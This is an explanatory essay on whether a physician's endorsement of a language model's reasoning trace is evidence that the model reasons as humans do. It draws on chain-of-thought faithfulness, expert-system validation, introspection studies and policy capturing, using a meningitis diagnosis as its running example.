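# Expert endorsement as evidence that an AI reasons the way humans do

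## What it means for an expert to endorse an AI's reasoning

Many AI systems write out a line of reasoning before answering. Specialists who read it sometimes report that they would reason about the case the same way. Such a report is an expert endorsement of the reasoning as well as the answer, and people readily take it as evidence that the system reasons the way humans do.

Suppose an infectious-disease physician reads a language model's response to the case of a 24-year-old man who has had a fever, a headache and a stiff neck since the previous day and has become drowsy. The response starts with the fever and stiff neck, which it lists as together suggesting meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. It then gives the rapid onset and the drowsiness as reasons to suspect bacteria rather than a virus, and it ends with advice to take blood cultures and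 start antibiotics at once. The diagnosis is correct, and the physician says, "That is how I would think about it."

Researchers already collect such remarks formally. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, lists reviews in which clinicians use a scale to rate how trustworthy and human-like a model's reasoning is.

Whether a model reasons like a physician matters because of the cases nobody has tested. A high score on familiar cases is good evidence that the model will get similar cases right, but much weaker evidence that it will be right about a patient unlike any in the set, because a model can reach that score in more than one way. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) contrasts reasoning like a physician with "highly successful, but superficial, pattern matching", but treats a full answer about which one models do as beyond its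 scope. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) argue that exam-style accuracy reveals little about whether a model reasons well over a patient's record.

If a 78-year-old woman on long-term steroids arrived confused, with a slight fever and a neck that moves freely, the physician would still think of meningitis, because she knows that age and steroids can mask the usual signs. If the model reaches its conclusions by the same process as the physician, we have reason to expect it to raise meningitis too, even if no test ever included such a patient. This is the appeal of process alignment, which is a match, at some stated level of detail, between the process that causes the AI's answers and the process that causes human experts' answers. A shared process would also carry over the physician's mistakes, but her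 colleagues have some idea where to look for those.

### Chains of thought, and what a reviewer sees of them

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes which token, a word or piece of a word, should come next. It adds that token to the passage and repeats the process. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or along with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a school arithmetic problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked how many apples the cafeteria has now, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9 before answering 9. Wei and colleagues got the model to do this by putting a few worked examples before the question. Developers now train models to write such text without the examples.

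Wei and colleagues chose the name "chain of thought" because the text "mimics a step-by-step thought process", and they left open what computations in the model support the answer. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects that calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking" is wishful and creates false confidence. The word "trace" is still useful for the text that a reviewer reads, provided that it isn't taken to imply anything about where the text came from.

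That text is often not the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, states that the reasoning customers can read is a summary written by a different model, and that no display setting returns the raw chain. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning either, though developers can request a summary. So the physician may have endorsed a summary written by another model. She could have read the whole chain if the hospital had run a model whose parameters anyone can download. A trace may also be an explanation that the model wrote on request, after it had answered.

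Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties of any explanation of a model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Either can occur without the other, but they were most concerned about explanations that are plausible and unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. Language models are prone to giving plausible but unfaithful explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training makes their explanations of their own answers plausible by default.

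An explanation can also be faithful and still look strange to a specialist. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "expert alignment", whether an explanation rests on the features a specialist would use, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. A model might correctly predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the patient's demeanour, where an experienced clinician would give more weight to age and temperature. Its explanation could report this accurately and read well. Process alignment requires a trace to have the right content and to be faithful, and a physician is well equipped to judge the content.

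### What experts can report about their own thinking

Researchers tried to match programs' reasoning to specialists' before language models existed. Expert systems, typical of the 1970s and 1980s, are programs that apply rules written from what human experts said they knew. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by the builders of a medical expert system called MYCIN, describes the two main parts of such a system as a knowledge base, which in MYCIN was mostly if-then rules, and an inference engine, which links the rules together. One rule might be that fever and a stiff neck are evidence of meningitis, and another that evidence of meningitis with a rapid onset makes bacteria a likely cause. Specialists could read such a chain of rules and criticise it.

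An expert system of this sort can show the actual rules it ran, so the main doubt is whether those rules match how the expert thinks. With a language model there is a second doubt, because the text it produces may not match the computation behind it.

A verbal report is what a person says about their own thinking. It is concurrent if the person speaks while making a decision and retrospective if they speak afterwards. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) uses this distinction. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that psychologists should treat verbal reports as data and, as with any other data, need to explain how they are produced. In their model, people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory, so the report leaves out anything that never reaches short-term memory.

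An expert's account of their reasoning may leave out much of their skill, because some of it is tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He gave the example of riding a bicycle, which people can do without necessarily being able to tell anyone how they keep their balance. A physician who senses that a patient is gravely ill before she can name a sign may be drawing on tacit knowledge.

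### Four assumptions between the remark and process alignment

To get from "that is how I would think about it" to process alignment, someone who hears the remark has to assume four things:

1. The physician knows how she reasons.
2. She compares the trace with that process and not with the textbook.
3. The trace reflects what the model computed.
4. The match holds for other cases and other experts.

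Each can fail even if she is sincere and the model diagnosed the young man correctly. If one fails, the model may still reason as she does, but her remark is weak evidence either way.

The doctor may not know how she herself reasons. Suppose she recognises the illness in a patient like this within seconds. Drowsiness after a single day of fever reminds her of other patients she has treated, and she is thinking about antibiotics before she has compared any diagnoses. She compares bacteria with viruses later, as a check or to have something to write in the notes. If a student asked how she had reached her conclusion, she would describe that comparison, because it is the part she can put into words. The AI's trace would then match her description of her reasoning, but not how she actually reached the diagnosis.

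The physician read a finished text and predicted how she would have reasoned. Her remark describes no particular episode of her own thinking, so it is neither a concurrent nor a retrospective report. Alona Fyshe says in Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) that when humans think out loud, it is safe in most circumstances to assume that their words match their thoughts. The physician was not thinking out loud, so that assumption does not automatically apply to her remark.

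A doctor judging an AI's reasoning trace may be comparing it with the textbook. She learned an orderly approach to fever with a stiff neck in medical school, teaches it, and expects to hear it from junior doctors. The same approach appears many times in the text that language models learn from, so when a trace follows it step by step, she may be recognising the lesson. Fyshe observes that traces sound like something a tutor might say. A tutor who explains a problem clearly may not have solved it that way.

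The phrase "how I would think" is ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point out that "clinical reasoning" can refer to a clinician's cognitive processes, observable performance or decisions, and they limit their own rubric to the reasoning expressed in a model's response. A physician who means performance can honestly approve of the trace as she would approve of a junior doctor's case presentation. Her approval establishes what psychologists call face validity, meaning that the trace looks right to those who inspect it, but her listeners take it as a finding about how the model thinks.

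The physician's medical training doesn't help her judge whether the trace reflects the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that no human reader can judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because a reader who already understood the model would not need one. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility. Their claim is slightly too strong for a written chain of thought, because the physician could object to a trace whose steps all favour a virus and whose answer is bacteria. But she would find no such inconsistency in a trace whose steps support its answer.

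A text can help a model produce an answer without describing how the model produced it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an analogy. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would use the board for intermediate results, but you might do several calculations in your head and write down only the outcome, or use abbreviations that only you understand. A visitor who read the board as a record of your thinking could easily misunderstand how you solved the problem, even though you could not have solved it without the board.

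The model is in a similar position. If *S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps and *M* is the model's computation, then

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where ⊕ means that the new token goes on the end. The text is the only thing that carries information from one step to the next, so it has real influence on the answer. Yet it contains the outputs of *M* and not its workings. Levy and colleagues compare a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that arises in counting problems, by using all the earlier numbers to find the next. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 in order to reach 42, but nobody could be sure from the list what calculation links them. A second program could add ten to every number that it stores and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. Its list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and a reader who took those figures at face value would be wrong about all of them.

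In the case of the young man with the stiff neck, the model may have settled on bacterial meningitis as soon as it processed the words "fever" and "stiff neck", because those words so often lead to that diagnosis in the text it learned from. It may then have added the sentences about onset and drowsiness only because discussions of such cases usually contain them. If so, what the physician sees as a careful weighing of evidence had no effect on the diagnosis. How often this happens, and for which kinds of question, is an empirical matter. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method of explanation might be faithful enough for one task or group of inputs but not for another.

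Even if the trace were faithful and matched the physician's real thinking, it would cover only one patient. The young man is close to the standard case of meningitis, where many different processes lead to the same diagnosis. With the 78-year-old woman on steroids, a model that depends on the stiff neck will probably miss her illness, while the physician, who treats a stiff neck as one sign among several, will still look for it. The physician's endorsement of the model's reasoning about the young man doesn't show which of these two processes the model uses.

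Other experts might also reason differently from the infectious-disease physician. An emergency doctor might begin with the young man's blood pressure and breathing and order antibiotics before settling on a diagnosis. A neurologist might begin by asking which part of the nervous system is affected. All three doctors could treat him correctly, but a trace that closely matched the infectious-disease physician's reasoning would match her colleagues' less well. Developers also commonly have the model pick each token partly at random, so a second run on the same patient can produce a trace that she would not recognise as her own way of thinking.

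## Deciding which claim about human-like reasoning is being tested

When the physician reads the model's trace and says she would think about the case that way, she could be making any of at least five claims. Each needs different evidence, so anyone testing her remark has to decide which claim to test.

| Claim | In the meningitis case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | The model diagnoses meningitis where she would and misses it where she would | Her answers and the model's on many cases, including unusual ones |
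| Same information used | Both diagnoses depend on the fever, the stiff neck, the rapid onset and the drowsiness | Pairs of cases that differ in one finding, to see whether both diagnoses change |
| Same intermediate conclusions | Both conclude that he has meningitis and that bacteria are the likelier cause | Signs of those conclusions in her thinking and in the model's computation, apart from the trace |
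| Same order of steps | Both recognise meningitis before comparing bacteria with viruses | What each has concluded partway through the case |
| Same underlying mechanism | The same basic operations, such as recalling similar patients, carry out the steps | A tested account of those operations in people and in the model |

The claims can't simply be ranked from weakest to strongest, because one can be true of a model while another is false. A model could rely on the same findings as the physician but give the stiff neck so much weight that it misses the diagnosis in the 78-year-old woman whose neck moves freely. It could also reach all of the physician's intermediate conclusions and then recommend the wrong antibiotic.

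The term "process alignment" is also ambiguous. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) use it for agreement between a user and an AI system on how the system will do a task, which includes giving the user some control over the process and a view into it. One of their examples is a coding assistant that tells the user which software libraries it will use to write a to-do app. A hospital could achieve this kind of alignment by letting the physician tell the model to consider bacterial causes first, even if the model worked in a way no human does. A colleague might think just as she does but take no instructions from her. Her endorsement is about whether the model reasons as she does, so "process alignment" here keeps its earlier meaning of a match between the model's process and the experts'.

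### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists met the same problem when they began writing programs to simulate human thought. In *Mind Body World*, Dawson (2013) explains a distinction associated with Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same architecture. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes architecture as the basic operations built into an information processor.

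"Every input" is a demanding condition. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when given those same numbers. An observer might guess that it repeats whatever it receives, but given 6 it returns 126. A rule that fits all six results is

*f*(*n*) = (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*,

because the product is zero for the first five numbers and 120 for the sixth. Now suppose the programmer reveals that the computer's last step adds 2*n* − *n* instead of *n*. No output could ever have exposed the difference, although the computer passes through different states on the way. The philosopher whose example this is would accept both rules as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about what the computer does, and for anyone asking about process he is surely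 right.

The physician and the model may agree on a set of ordinary patients but disagree on the woman on steroids, just as two algorithms can agree on the numbers 1 to 5 but differ on 6. The model's algorithm matters because a hospital can't test the model on every future patient. If the hospital could establish weak equivalence to a good physician over all of them, it might not care about the algorithm.

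Matching the physician's answers is also different from being correct. A model that is weakly equivalent to the physician makes her mistakes too, so an accuracy score against confirmed diagnoses doesn't measure equivalence. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) describes tests of a personnel selection program in which the human expert had missed or misread something in several cases. Where the program decided those cases correctly, its greater accuracy made it less like the expert.

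Raw agreement can mislead as well, because two diagnosticians who both usually choose the commonest diagnosis will often agree by luck. O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend a statistic called kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance. In their example, an expert and a system sort 20 cases into three categories and agree on 65% of them. Chance alone would give about 49%, so kappa is only 0.32, and with so few cases even that could be luck.

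### The level at which two processes can match

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level describes what the system works out, such as a diagnosis from a patient's findings. The algorithmic level describes the procedure it follows and how it represents information, and the implementational level describes its physical parts. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes that Pylyshyn and others proposed parallel schemes.

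Weak equivalence is a match at the computational level. Dawson explains that researchers who simulate thought ignore the implementational level, because hydraulic channels, electronic components and neural circuits can all perform the same logical operation. So running on chips doesn't count against the claim that the model reasons as the physician does.

Architecture is a harder obstacle. A language model can draw on every word of the case each time it computes a token, while the physician holds only part of the case in short-term memory. This difference is probably enough to rule out strong equivalence under Dawson's definition. Buller's definition is easier to meet because it compares only the procedures, not what runs them. Buller counts two weakly equivalent procedures as strongly equivalent if each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other and the states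 follow each other in the same way. For a physician and a language model, this is close to claiming that both reach the same intermediate conclusions in the same order, which is about as much as anyone could hope to show.

A claim that a model follows the same steps as a person must also specify how fine those steps are. Buller imagines a person solving a logic problem who reports noticing that a certain rule applied to two of the lines. He argues that this noticing is not an elementary step, since many different unconscious procedures could produce it. Similarly, a physician may notice that fever and a stiff neck together suggest meningitis. A model could share that step but reach it in a quite different way.

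A serious attempt to match steps takes a lot of work. Dawson recounts how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a person think aloud while solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. The person took twenty minutes and spoke 2,186 words. Newell and Simon turned the words into a graph of 238 states of knowledge, one of which might be that R is odd, linked by the operations that led from one state to another. They then wrote a program of 14 rules, which accounted for 75 to 80 percent of the graph. The physician has supplied no such record of her steps, and nobody has counted how many of them the model's trace reproduces.

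Chow (1994) objected that this way of validating a model risks being circular, because researchers build the model from a person's narrative and then judge it against data of the same kind. A similar worry applies to language models, since they learn from physicians' written accounts of cases.

The questions a system takes longest to answer are also evidence about its algorithm, because they give a clue to how it stores information. Dawson compares a table of distances between cities in Alberta with a map. Anyone can read off the table that Edmonton and Fort McMurray are 439 kilometres apart, but working out the direction from one to the other takes much more effort. On a map, the direction is easy to see, but finding the distance requires measuring.

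Dawson also counts shared errors as evidence of a shared algorithm. Buller disagrees because errors are outputs, so two weakly equivalent systems make the same errors whatever their algorithms. His argument is sound if the physician and the model give the same output for every patient, but nobody knows that they do. If both tended to miss meningitis in the same unusual group of patients, a shared process could explain it, but so could having learned the mistake from the same books.

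### Appropriate advice and "correct" reasoning

Many users of a diagnostic program do not need it to think like a physician. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote that a consultation program such as MYCIN "need not be a psychological model". It mattered to them that the program and a human expert used the same or similar knowledge to reach the same or similar answers. Edward Shortliffe, one of the chapter's authors, drew a related distinction in 1981 between a program whose advice is appropriate and one whose reasoning is "correct".

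MYCIN could explain itself. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the user could type WHY. MYCIN would show that it was trying to determine the category of the organism, list what it had already established about the organism's staining and shape, and print the rule that made the answer relevant. The explanation accurately described how the program worked, without implying that a physician would go through the same steps.

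O'Keefe and O'Leary give two reasons to examine a system's reasoning even when its advice is good. Users who inspect the reasoning and don't find it believable will disregard the result, and developers who want to extend the system to a larger domain need reasoning that also works there. An expert's endorsement helps with the first problem. The second is the same problem as the untested patients, and solving it requires a trace that reflects the process the model will use on new cases.

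### If simulated reasoning is reasoning

Some philosophers would say that looking for a process behind the text is too strict a test. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a system is reasoning if it solves problems by imitating the way people think them through step by step. On their view, reasoning can be purely behavioural. They point out that people learn much of their reasoning by imitating others and often use a shortcut without understanding why it works. They add that models, unlike a parrot repeating sounds, can build on their own intermediate text and correct it.

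This is a reasonable case for using the word "reasoning", but it doesn't settle whether the models reason the way humans do. The infectious-disease physician and the neurologist both reason about the young man, but in different ways. Kempt and Lavie describe the models' reasoning as "fundamentally different" from ours because the models lack common sense and their words aren't grounded in experience, so they expect it to be brittle. They would rather ask whether the reasoning is "human-level" than "human-like".

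They also consider a stronger view, that a trace puts into words the reasoning the underlying computation has carried out. If so, reading a trace would be a good way to learn about that reasoning. They think this is possible but see limited reason to believe that models do it yet. Experiments on faithfulness bear on the question more directly than philosophical argument does.

### What kind of validity an endorsement provides

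Researchers who validated expert systems borrowed several kinds of validity from psychology and the social sciences. One of these, criterion validity, is assessed by comparing a system's results with an external standard. For the meningitis model, the standard could be laboratory-confirmed diagnoses or specialists' diagnoses. MYCIN's evaluators compared the system with human experts in a blinded evaluation. O'Keefe and O'Leary observed that criterion validity dominated the field because most developers had collected knowledge from experts piece by piece, without a theory to test it against.

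Content validity is closer to what people take the physician's remark to mean. *Validation of Expert Systems*, a study of a program that recommended employee benefits, defines it as using the same inputs and processes as experts. A model can mention the right inputs in its trace even if they didn't affect the diagnosis.

"Construct validity" has more than one meaning. The benefits study assesses it by whether expert and novice decisions differ. O'Keefe and O'Leary define it as validation against the theory on which a system is based. Their definition suits process alignment better if the theory is about how physicians reason. Suppose that, according to the theory, physicians treat a stiff neck as one sign among several and are less reassured by its absence when a patient is old and on steroids. The evidence for the model's construct validity is then stronger if its diagnoses shift in the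 same way when a tester changes the patient's age and medication.

O'Keefe and O'Leary list three comparisons that bear on construct validity: the system with a theory of how the expert reasons, that theory with the expert, and the system with the expert. The first two are difficult, so developers usually prefer the third. An endorsement is a quick version of the third comparison, and it leaves the theory unstated and untested.

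The endorsement does establish face validity, which is the weakest of these as evidence about process. Buller counts data as relevant to a choice between theories only if they give grounds for preferring one to another. A model that jumps from "stiff neck" to meningitis and one that weighs all four findings could produce the same trace, so we can't tell from the physician's approval which model produced it.

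Readers can also mistake meaning they supply themselves for meaning in the text. Dawson describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that placed fragments of a user's sentences into ready-made templates. Some users were hard to convince that it wasn't human. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, concluded that they were contributing most of the meaning themselves. Similarly, a physician who reads in a model's output that fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis knows why they do, and may credit the model with the same knowledge.

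O'Keefe and O'Leary were equally doubtful about having the expert whose knowledge went into a system "sign off" on its performance. They thought this was convenient for legal liability but called its value as validation "very debatable". For prototypes, they described a method that combines face validation with tests of the components and of the whole system on cases.

Face validity is useful in that supporting role. Scott and colleagues thought that experts would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions, and even a sound program can't help patients if nobody accepts it. Inspection also catches gross errors, since a physician would notice within seconds if a trace treated a stiff neck as evidence against meningitis. Such a rejection is often more informative than approval, although a model could reach a diagnosis sensibly and describe its reasoning badly. O'Keefe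 and O'Leary warn, however, that a polished interface can give a poorly validated system undeserved credibility.

### Which human the model should resemble

"The way humans reason" could refer to one expert, the typical expert or the textbook method. Newell and Simon chose one person, which allowed a detailed comparison but revealed little about anyone else. A hospital that matched its model to a single physician would have the same problem, and the model would also reproduce her idiosyncrasies.

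There may be no typical expert to compare a program with. In the benefits study, the program's recommendations did not differ significantly from those of experts. But the experts agreed closely with each other only on some benefits, including dental care and long-term disability cover, and not on others, including life insurance. Where experts disagree, there is no single expert answer for a program to match, so O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest measuring agreement among the experts before comparing any of them with the system. Reasoning processes are even harder to average than recommendations. If half of all specialists began with the patient's blood pressure and half with the neck, an average of the two would not describe how any specialist reasons.

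The textbook method is easy to write down and the same for everyone, which makes it a convenient standard for teaching or auditing. A model that follows it may give good advice in a form that physicians can check. But following it would not make the model reason like physicians, who may use the method mainly to explain what they have already recognised.

A claim precise enough to test might be that, in adults with suspected meningitis, the same findings change the model's diagnosis and the diagnoses of most infectious-disease specialists. This claim doesn't cover the order of reasoning steps or the underlying mechanism. It would count against the claim if removing the stiff neck from a case changed the model's diagnosis but not most of the specialists' diagnoses, even if the model's reasoning trace looked familiar.

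## Finding out how well people can report their own reasoning

In her remark about the trace, the physician assumes that she knows how she reasons. Psychologists test this kind of self-knowledge by changing something about a decision, measuring whether the change affects what people decide, and then asking them for their reasons. If people leave out a factor that the experiment showed affected their decision, or cite one that had no effect, their account is at least partly wrong.

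### The reasons people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case against such self-knowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

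People also claimed influences that weren't there. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. Afterwards, 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect on any rating.

An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, is closer to diagnosis because the participants had a problem to solve. They had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some participants a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint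 and denied that the real one had helped, so the people who named the real hint may only have guessed correctly.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people usually explain a decision by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by consulting a memory of making it. If so, an outsider should be able to guess what they will say. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant. Versions of the file differed in five factors, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed what the effects would be.

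| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were right about intelligence, where everybody knows that credentials should count, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. Both groups were wrong about the other three ratings, and in much the same way.

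Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The physician would have trouble meeting that standard, because any medical student could guess that fever and a stiff neck make her think of meningitis. She could give the same correct explanation without having observed her own reasoning.

### Objections to the stocking study and its relatives

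Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, went further. They argued that the results don't hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the features of an experiment that suggest to participants what they ought to say, and that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively. The correlations in the job-applicant study are weaker evidence than they look because each compares averages for only five factors. Critics who reanalysed that study found evidence that the participants did have access to their own mental processes.

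Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, offer an explanation of the stockings result that doesn't require unconscious influence. People usually examine a row of items from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the newer pair unless it seems worse, she will choose the last of several identical pairs. She will be telling the truth when she says that she judged them on quality, because position affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, a choice that nobody would say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced.

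This is a good defence of the shopper's honesty but a weaker defence of her account of the process, because the account leaves out the rule that decided her choice. That rule would predict the next shopper's choice much better than the word "quality" would, and the point of learning how the physician and the model reason is to predict what they will do with new patients. The shopper might have been able to describe her rule if an interviewer had asked about it, but none did.

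Newell and Shanks also point to later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could. Their broader conclusion, that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions, is more controversial. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that this conclusion understates the evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agreed that nobody had shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but warned against ruling out unconscious influences altogether.

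A pattern across 52 shoppers can't show which of them gave a false reason, since some would have chosen the right-most pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who did. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once on only 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and on no more than 26% even when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed.

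Most people therefore explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a switch, found those explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as the ordinary ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde. Others still fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it.

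*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this effect, called choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. It also occurs with taste and smell, where people notice no more than a third of the switches. According to the paper that reported the original experiment, the results support no conclusion about what causes the effect. A preference between two strangers' faces is also not much like a diagnosis. The physician has firm views about meningitis and would object to a trace that treated a stiff neck as reassuring. She is more likely to accept a trace that differs from her thinking on something she has no firm view about, such as which finding came first.

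### Skill without a description

In those studies people misreported the causes of a single choice. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked whether people who have learned a skill can say what they have learned. Participants ran computer simulations, including one of a sugar factory in which they set the number of workers to try to reach a target output. Output depended on both the workforce and the previous output, so the same number of workers could give different results.

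Over three experiments, practice made people significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them afterwards. Verbal instruction improved their answers but, on its own, not their control. Someone could therefore explain the factory well but run it badly, or the reverse.

The result is easy to overstate. Newell and Shanks argue that experimenters often test whether participants know the rule built into a task when participants have learned something else, such as what worked in particular situations. A participant who remembers that 700 workers brought output back to target last time could report that, but might still fail a questionnaire about how the system works. Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, ran four further experiments to determine when skill is accompanied by reportable knowledge and when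 it is not, which suggests that neither outcome is universal.

The finding about instruction is the more worrying one for the physician. She learned how to describe the diagnosis of meningitis in medical school and how to make it over years on the wards, so she may have learned the two separately. Builders of expert systems had a similar difficulty when they asked specialists to state their rules.

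### The weights judges state and the weights they use

An expert can be right about which findings matter and wrong about how much. Policy capturing is a method of estimating those weights from an expert's decisions. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed describing a clinician's judgement *J* as a weighted sum of the available pieces of information, or cues:

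*J* = *A*₁*X*₁ + *A*₂*X*₂ + … + *A*ₖ*X*ₖ.

A researcher gives the clinician many cases, records the judgements and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce them.

Suppose the physician reads eight invented cases of patients with a fever, covering every combination of three cues: a stiff neck, drowsiness and rapid onset. She rates the likelihood of bacterial meningitis from 0 to 100. She gives a patient with none of these cues a 10. A stiff neck adds 40, drowsiness adds 20 and rapid onset adds 10, though she has never thought of her ratings in those terms. The researcher sees only the eight ratings but can recover these amounts by comparing averages. The four patients with a stiff neck average 65 and the four without average 25, a difference of 40.

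To compare cues, Hoffman defined the relative weight of cue *i* as

*w*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / *R*².

Here *r*ᵢ is the correlation between the cue and the ratings, *β*ᵢ is the cue's regression coefficient when all the variables are on a common scale, and *R*² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the equation accounts for. Her ratings fit the equation exactly, so *R*² is 1. The cues are uncorrelated across the eight cases, so *β*ᵢ equals *r*ᵢ. For the stiff neck both are 0.87, which gives a weight of 0.76.

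The researcher then asks her to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much she relied on each, and she gives 40, 30 and 30.

| Cue | Amount added to rating | Correlation with ratings | Relative weight | Weight she states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff neck | 40 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Drowsiness | 20 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Rapid onset | 10 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Some of the gap comes from the formula, which in effect squares the amounts when cues are uncorrelated. Dividing each amount by their total of 70 would instead give weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. By that measure she is right about drowsiness, but she still understates the stiff neck and overstates the onset.

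A score calculated from her stated weights would still correlate at 0.94 with her actual ratings. John and Edwards (1978) point out in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* that almost any set of weights gives similar totals when the cues are uncorrelated or positively correlated. The error in her stated weights shows only in particular patients. On the same scale, those weights imply a rating of 52 for a drowsy patient with rapid onset and a supple neck, whom she actually rates 40. They imply 38 for a patient whose only cue is a stiff neck, whom she rates 50. A model that reasoned as she says she does would put these two patients in the opposite order to hers.

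Real experts make errors like hers. In *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed studies that compared the weights judges stated with the weights captured from their judgments, and found serious discrepancies in all of them. Judges tended to overrate minor cues and underrate major ones. In a later study of 13 stockbrokers, which Newell and Shanks describe, the correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.34.

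Yet Nisbett and Wilson were surprised that stated and captured weights matched at all, since they had found little accuracy elsewhere. They suggested that clinicians and stockbrokers were repeating rules from their training. To test this, they recommended asking experts for their weights before they see any cases, or asking what weights the average colleague would use. If those answers predict an expert's decisions as well as the weights the expert reports afterward, the later report adds nothing.

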